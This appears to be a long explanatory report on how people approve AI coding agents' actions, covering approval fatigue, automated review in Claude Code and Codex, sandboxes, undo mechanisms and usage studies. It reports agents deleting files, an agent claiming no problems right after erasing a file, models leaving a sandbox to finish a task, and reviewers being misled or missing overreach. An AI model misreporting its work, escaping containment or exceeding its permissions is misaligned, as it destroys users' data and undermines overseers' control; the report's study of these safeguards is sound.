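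To answer a permission prompt well, a person needs to know what the action would do, whether it serves the task they set, and what it could damage. Suppose an agent is installing software and asks to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs the code in setup.py, but the prompt shows only the file's name. The prompt would look the same whether the script installed a package or deleted a folder. To find out what the script does, the person would have to read it, along with any other programs it starts.

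*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this command as an example of a request that looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. It also discusses `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program in the language Rust. Such programs usually include components written by strangers. If one of these is malicious, the build can run a hidden script that reads the key the user needs to log in to other computers, even though the approval prompt shows only `cargo build`.

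Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In another of their examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the old and new words. The script changed nothing else, but the user would have needed to know several shell commands to confirm that. The prompt also let the user turn off future approval requests for `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the agent has permission to change.

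According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. This gives users less information than they get when approving a plan or a file edit, where they can see which lines will change. Some products ask only whether to allow "this action", with no context.

Even when a command is clear, the user can't tell from it alone whether it fits the task or whether anyone has backed up what it would delete. The user may know these things or be able to find them out, but the approval prompt rarely helps.

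### How software practitioners decide

People who can't tell exactly what a command does can still judge it by other signs. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their decisions depended mainly on the considerations in this table.

| Consideration | What practitioners reported |
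|---|---|
| Scope | Interviewees were more comfortable when the agent stayed within one file or folder |
| Risk | 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully; 56.1% would never grant administrator access |
| Fit with the task | 67.3% were less likely to allow an action that didn't match the task |
| Familiarity | 57.0% were more likely to allow an action if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation |
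| Environment | 82.2% were more likely to allow an action in an isolated environment; 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects |

These rules of thumb are sensible, but they work best when the danger is visible in the request. Most of these practitioners would be wary of a request to delete a folder, but they might not be wary of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, even if the script deletes the same folder.

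Fewer than half of the respondents (47.7 percent) said they read requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and a quarter focused on the command or the title. One interviewee felt that careful reading defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully.

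People may not notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews for the same project, one user described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly gave answers like "yes" and "no". A user can answer this way for a whole session without evaluating any of the requests.

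Refusing a request can also leave unclear what the agent may still do. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. The paper therefore recommends that products let users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach. Where a product lacks this option, a user can at least add a sentence to the refusal, such as "Don't delete anything in this folder by any method."

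### Reports of agents damaging files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. In 40 percent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, the user permanently lost at least some data or suffered a leak that could not be undone.

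The researchers attributed each report to one or more causes. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

Auto-approval was therefore involved more than twice as often as an uninformative prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because there are too many and they reveal too little. This is plausible, but public reports can't establish how often it happens. They come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem. The reports probably also undercount carelessness, since a user who lost files after approving a clear request may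 not mention that they hadn't read it.

### Habituation before AI agents

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, even if they never decide to ignore it. Psychologists call this habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply after the second exposure to a security warning and fell further with each repetition.

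Android phones were an early large-scale example. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it could do, such as send text messages. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant, so attention alone would not have been enough for most people.

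The system was still of some use. Felt and colleagues found that a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions. The researchers suggested that this minority could protect others by warning them in app reviews. That would be hard with an agent's requests, because each one arises from a particular user's task and nobody else will see it.

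Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that develops as people repeatedly click "approve". Habituation is probably only one cause. A user may also deliberately decide that the fiftieth request is not worth reading when the first 49 were harmless.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

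The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. With this many people, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated review, in which a second model checks each action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

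| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that automated review allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so a person who reviews this inattentively adds almost nothing as a second check.

Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason for the poor overall result, because more than four in five testers approved the command even when it came early. Some may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command or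 seen any reason to worry about it.

The testers did have some reason not to worry, since they were working in an environment set up for the study and none of their own code was at risk. Most of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they were more willing to allow actions in an isolated environment, and a tester who thought the same way might have read a destructive command and still approved it. The 13.6 percent may therefore understate how many dangerous commands people would catch on their own computers. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

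The lack of real stakes explains the decline within sessions less well, because the stakes were equally low at the beginning and the end. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making automated review the default. The article includes neither the dangerous commands nor a breakdown by type, so readers can't check how obvious the danger was. The numbers may still be right, but an independent replication with published commands would be more convincing. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them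 safe, but pointed out that automated review had still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

People have done much better in other experiments. With a conventional prompt, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 percent of bad requests. In Yan's simulation, people without a software background who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of overreach. But bad requests made up half of the total in the first study and more than a third in the second, and judging requests was the participants' only job. The testers were busy with coding tasks and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use agents. The wording of the prompts and the kinds of harm also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any single factor.

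### Whether a high approval rate means inattention

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent, so the share of refusals has more than halved, from 7 to 3 percent. Users may have become less careful, but refusals would also fall if the agent made fewer bad requests.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are reading. Suppose b is the share of requests that the user should refuse, d is the share of those that they do refuse, and f is the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. Then

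refusal rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

If 3 percent of requests are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those has a refusal rate of 3 percent. A user who catches only 13.6 percent of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 2.7 percent of the good ones also refuses about 3 percent overall (0.03 × 0.136 + 0.97 × 0.027). Both users approve about 97 percent of requests, but the second lets through 86 percent of the bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Researchers can tell the two users apart only if they know which requests were bad, as they did in the tester study.

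Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. This suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more closely than individual actions, because a plan gives them more to disagree with and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one.

Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who said "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 percent for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for requests to use the internet or outside services. Overall, 64 percent gave one of these answers for at least one type, as did 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed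 most or all of the agent's code.

Many users have also turned off some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing every command, because an agent that can run any Python program can use one to delete files, even if the ordinary delete command still needs approval.

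Sixty-two percent of users had also at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks turned off. Some of these users had probably thought it through. A developer who runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project loses little by letting it do anything there. But a rule written for that copy can do much more harm if it also applies to the developer's real project folder.

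### Prompts that people are more likely to read

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. It tested the shortest and fullest prompts, described earlier, and two in between, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
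| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence on their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Adding the sentence about the effect seems to have reduced bad approvals further and saved about five seconds, but with so few people the further reduction could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with or without the sentence. A wrong sentence could also mislead people, so the researchers linked the sentence to the recorded events behind it to let the reader check it.

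The facts should come from software that records what the agent does, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent had just erased a file when it reported that no problems had occurred.

Other studies also suggest that people catch more problems when they can see an effect. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that produced no visible sign. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Careful people may be more inclined to inspect changes, so the survey doesn't show that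 inspecting them made developers more careful.

Plain language probably helps too, especially for people who don't program. Yan's participants saw descriptions such as "Add $12 travel insurance", with the tool's technical name behind an icon. But no experiment here compares a plain description with a raw command for the same action, so it isn't clear how much of the participants' better result came from the wording.

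The case for fewer prompts is strong, but the evidence that they make people more attentive is mixed. The decline after 50 prompts in the tester study suggests that cutting routine requests would leave people more attentive to the rest. But in Yan's simulation, people who saw an average of 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw an average of 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. People who know that a model has approved some actions may also assume that it has checked the others. Removing prompts is safest for actions the user can undo. Zhong and colleagues tested a file system that kept changes reversible until the user accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, it reduced user interactions without lowering the agents' success rate.

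Varying a prompt's appearance can slow habituation. Anderson and colleagues tested a warning that looked different each time, using brain imaging in one experiment and mouse movements in another. People habituated to it substantially less than to a conventional warning. Varying the appearance would do little for someone who notices the prompt but can't understand the command in it.

For the Lisbon trip, the prompt "Allow the payment tool to run?" would give the traveller nothing to judge. A better prompt would show that the agent is about to pay €235 for the Monday evening flight, €25 more than the fare it first found, and that cancelling would cost €20. The price would come from the airline's payment page instead of the agent's summary. The traveller could then judge the payment without knowing anything about the tool.

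## Replacing human approval with automated review, sandboxes and undo

Three main methods let an agent ask people for approval less often. A second model can judge each action, the agent can run in a sandbox that limits the damage from its mistakes, or its actions can be made easy to undo. Automated review raises the chance of stopping a bad action, while sandboxes and undo reduce the harm if the action goes ahead.

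### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's form of automated review is auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. It does not review file reads and searches, because they change nothing. It also does not review edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect and reverse them if they use Git. The user's standing rules apply before any review, but auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to the reviewing model.

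The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for instance by stating that the user had already agreed. Leaving out tool results keeps instructions planted in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer. In a test, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach when the company put both back. A version given only the actions missed the least overreach, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

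This design limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The reviewer can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because writing it was one of the agent's actions. But for a `setup.py` that came with the project, the reviewer has little more information than a person reading the approval prompt.

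The review has two steps. A fast check answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the same information before deciding. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way.

Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and the person gets permission prompts again. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these thresholds can't be changed. In an unattended run, the agent carries on with the rest of its work without taking the blocked action.

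### What auto mode misses

In March, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 that agents had taken for its employees, 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions, and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach let through | Invented data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
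| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the fast one flagged, so it can allow some of those but can't catch any that the fast one missed. On 10,000 harmless actions, it prevents about 810 wrong refusals. If there were also ten cases of overreach, it would let through about one more than the fast check alone. That may be a good trade when a mistake does little harm, but a poor one when the extra miss deletes a customer database.

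With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the current default is Sonnet 5. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied invented attacks that had got past the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12 to 7 percent, though Anthropic had seen some of those cases while making the changes.

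In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user's instruction was "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The reviewer treated this as consent to a force push, a command that can overwrite the code's shared history, although the instruction didn't mention one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

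In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it may have copies on both the user's computer and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the local copies. The reviewer is instructed to treat everything that the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

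The two requests are about equally vague, so a user can't count on the reviewer to detect the vagueness every time. It helps to name the target and the limit, as in "Delete the local branches I've already merged, and leave the server alone." The reviewer applies limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it finds them by rereading the conversation at each check. Compaction can remove the message that set the limit, much as it removed Summer Yue's instruction, but it doesn't remove a standing rule.

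### When a careful person does better

Whether a 17 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned all checks off, and arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully.

The table gives rough estimates of the average time lost per action, counting prompts and repairs, for the earlier example of an agent tidying a folder. In that example, there is a 0.002 chance that the agent moves files it shouldn't, and a prompt takes 5 seconds to answer. The estimates leave out the short delay that automated review adds and the occasional wrong refusal.

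| Who checks | A mistake takes 1 hour to repair | A mistake takes 100 hours to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.2 s | 720 s |
| A person who always notices | 5 s | 5 s |
| A person who notices 13.6% of bad requests | 11.2 s | 627 s |
| Automated review that catches 83% | 1.2 s | 122 s |

For small mistakes, automated review beats even a perfectly attentive person because it takes none of their time. The attentive person does better once a mistake would take more than about four hours to repair, but an inattentive person never does better than automated review. This supports Anthropic's advice that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves, but only for people who will read what they approve.

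### The comparison from real use

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, which extended it to many people who don't program. A later version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* no longer limits the default to certain plans for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Users can still choose another mode.

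Besides the study with 1,053 testers, the company justified the August change with a comparison from real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was also lower at every other level of severity tested.

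The comparison was not randomized. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have differed from other users in experience or in the work they did. Some of them also choose a mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manually approved sessions will contain more serious harm partly because they offer more chances to cause it. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and a session with more actions has more opportunities to go wrong.

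The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of those in auto mode. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then involve serious harm, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. The comparison gives some reassurance that auto mode isn't causing a large number of serious accidents, but it can't establish that switching to auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

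Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects to relying on automated review while some dangerous actions still get through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm. His objection is strongest for irreversible losses, because a low miss rate doesn't help someone who has lost the only copy of their data.

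### Automated review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reached Codex users in April 2026. It works with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without approval but can't use the network. To do anything outside the sandbox, the agent has to request approval, and Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user.

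Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. The proportions vary with the work and the settings, but in this example the sandbox alone spared the user more than nine in ten possible prompts.

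The two companies chose differently about what the reviewer should see.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Most commands and outside actions that no standing rule settles | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that need approval |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's messages to the user and relevant tool results |
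| When it stops the agent or returns to the person | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer sees tool results, so it can check whether job abc123 was really in the list, but those results may contain misleading text. It can also look up missing facts, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that it rarely does. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again.

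In tests, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9 percent may be bad requests that somebody approved without reading, so that figure is not strictly an error rate. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach and missed 9.7 percent. Anthropic's auto mode had a higher miss rate, 17 percent, but on real cases. Auto mode also did better on invented cases than on real ones, although the invented cases concerned a different kind of harm.

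Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison of its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The test covered only prompt injection and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models. Without any review, the average success rate was 0.09 percent against the Claude models and 19.03 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test left out the safeguards in each company's browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

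Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They found ways to mislead it in their own tests, and it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### What a sandbox can and can't contain

A sandbox is an enforced limit on what the agent can reach, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 percent.

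Anthropic uses three designs. The Claude chat app runs code in a temporary space on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project folder, and blocks the network unless the user permits it. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one that can access only the folders the user has shared. The user can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Anthropic chose the stricter boundary for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands.

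A sandbox does not protect the files inside it from the agent. If a user shares the folder containing the only copy of a thesis, the agent can still ruin the thesis. Information can also leave through channels the sandbox permits, since permission to contact a website covers everything the site allows, including uploads. OpenAI manages this risk among its own staff by keeping lists of permitted and blocked sites and requiring approval before Codex contacts any other site (OpenAI, 2026).

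Sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new tool needs configuring and many tasks need network access. A capable agent may also look for a way around its sandbox. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task.

For the Lisbon trip, a sandbox on the traveller's computer would restrict the agent very little, because the payment and the message to Marta both take effect on somebody else's servers. The card limit caps what the agent can spend, and the sending tool lets it write only to Marta's address.

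### Drafts, delays and snapshots

An undo lets people judge an action by its result, which is often easier than predicting the result from a command. Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument for language models in GoEx (2024), an early design for software that runs a model's actions. They proposed that people check actions afterwards, and that the software provide an undo where possible and limit the potential damage where it isn't. Later systems have applied the idea to particular kinds of action. For example, the file system by Zhong and colleagues keeps changes to files reversible until the user accepts them.

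| Method | What the person can take back | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Staged draft: the agent prepares the action and a person completes it | Anything in the draft, until they approve it | Actions with no draft stage, such as opening a private file |
| Delayed sending: the software holds a message or order for a set time | The whole action, until the time runs out | Mistakes nobody notices in time, and anything urgent |
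| Snapshot: the software saves a copy before each change | The saved files or records | Changes it didn't record, and anything outside the system |
| Compensating action: the agent cancels, refunds or corrects | Most of the effect, sometimes for a fee | What other people have already seen or done |

Programmers have long used pull requests as staged drafts, which colleagues can inspect before the change joins the main code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check that counts how many people still have to approve a pull request. The policy behind the check can require more approvals for some parts of the code and let Claude approve changes to others. However, anyone can read a pull request in a public project as soon as the agent opens it, so auto mode reviews its text for private details.

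A delay is useful only if somebody checks the action before the delay ends. Gmail can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person to catch their own typo but doesn't help if their agent emails a client at 2 a.m. An agent that works overnight would need to hold its messages until morning. Holding a ticket purchase that long has its own risk, since the fare may rise.

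Snapshots can have gaps that users don't expect. Claude Code saves copies of files before the agent changes them with its editing tools, and Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains how developers can offer the same feature in agents they build. But Anthropic warns users that these copies don't cover changes made by shell commands, so rewinding can't restore a file that the agent deleted with one. Automated review partly fills this gap. Auto mode's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Before a command that might discard unsaved changes, the software also checks Git for such changes and passes the result to the reviewer.

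### What the person still decides

Someone has to define what the automated reviewer should trust. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organization can add the code, storage and websites that it trusts. "Never" and "ask" rules still apply before the reviewer checks an action, so users who want to check every payment can keep the approval prompt for payments and drop the others.

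Reviewers judge whether an action is safe and authorized, but the person might still have preferred a different one. Auto mode may make that preference harder to discover, because it encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the request depends on the answers. With a similar setting, the traveller's agent might choose between Monday evening and Tuesday morning without mentioning that there was a choice. A traveller who cares which one it picks has to say so at the start.

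Some users still check messages to other people themselves. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. She also describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common the habit is. Students in the OpenClaw study had a similar concern, and minded most about the email that went out in their name.

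The person also has to deal with repeated refusals, which make auto mode pause. The reviewer may lack information about the company's systems, or the agent may keep trying to do something it shouldn't. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on, so someone who clicks "yes" from habit overrules the reviewer without learning why it blocked the agent.

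## How people extend an agent's freedom with experience

People change how much freedom they give an agent as they get used to it, and product logs record some of those changes.

### Anthropic's usage study of February 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API that other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API data covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could see only individual tool calls. Claude classified the interactions because privacy limits kept staff from reading the transcripts.

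The first two rows of the table compare Claude Code users by experience, and the last two compare dates. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
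| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | Little change |

Until mid-January, the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily longer across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But a slow or stuck agent also produces long turns. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling. Because these turns are so rare, the typical user saw no difference.

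On the API, 73 percent of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The 73 percent figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. The 0.8 percent figure is for single actions, and the chance of an irreversible action is higher over a longer run. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 20 actions would have a 15 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰).

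Humans were involved in 67 percent of calls for complex work, compared with 87 percent for the simplest tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, even if the work needs more supervision.

### How auto-approval and interruptions can both rise

Experienced users don't interrupt the agent less often, although greater trust alone should have that effect. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned the prompts off can correct the agent only by stopping it or waiting until it finishes.

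This change of method is unlikely to account for the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt a fixed share *m* of turns when they approve by hand and a fixed share *a* when they don't, and that turns divide between the two in the same proportions as sessions. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5% for new users, and

0.6m + 0.4a = 9% for experienced users,

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often without prompts as with them. A gap that large is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupt more under the same settings, perhaps because they attempt harder tasks or recognize trouble sooner.

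Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline was measured by date, not by each user's experience, so it doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions with experience, but it shows that more freedom need not bring more interruptions.

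### Growing trust and its rivals

The curves for auto-approval and interruptions cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Selection alone could produce the whole rise in auto-approval. Suppose 80 percent of new users are casual users who auto-approve 15 percent of their sessions, the other 20 percent are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40 percent, and neither group's rate changes with experience. The average for new users is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 percent. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average there is 40 percent. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show whether individuals change, but the published curves pool everyone who reached each point.

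Habit is another possible cause, since practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to becoming less careful with familiar prompts. A person who approves everything anyway may see no loss in turning the prompts off. But inattention would not make people interrupt the agent more often, so habit can't be the only cause.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the increase may only reflect people discovering that they could change the setting.

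People may also delegate more because they know their subject well enough to state exactly what they want and recognize a bad result, whatever they think of the agent in general. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' command of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A prompt typically led to about five actions in a novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Much of that gap came from other differences, such as the kind of work. After adjustment for these, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent more from bottom to top (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

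In a March report on usage, Anthropic (2026) found that chat app users who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate a task outright, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. This group is also self-selected, since people who gave up on Claude are not in the data, but the result makes it hard to treat growing trust as a general effect of experience. The logs show only that heavy users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand.

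### What has changed since February

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides data from outside the AI companies, covering almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and one turn in a thousand lasted almost an hour or more. In another 45.7 percent of turns, users objected to the agent's work without interrupting it, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure, so a count of interruptions misses most objections.

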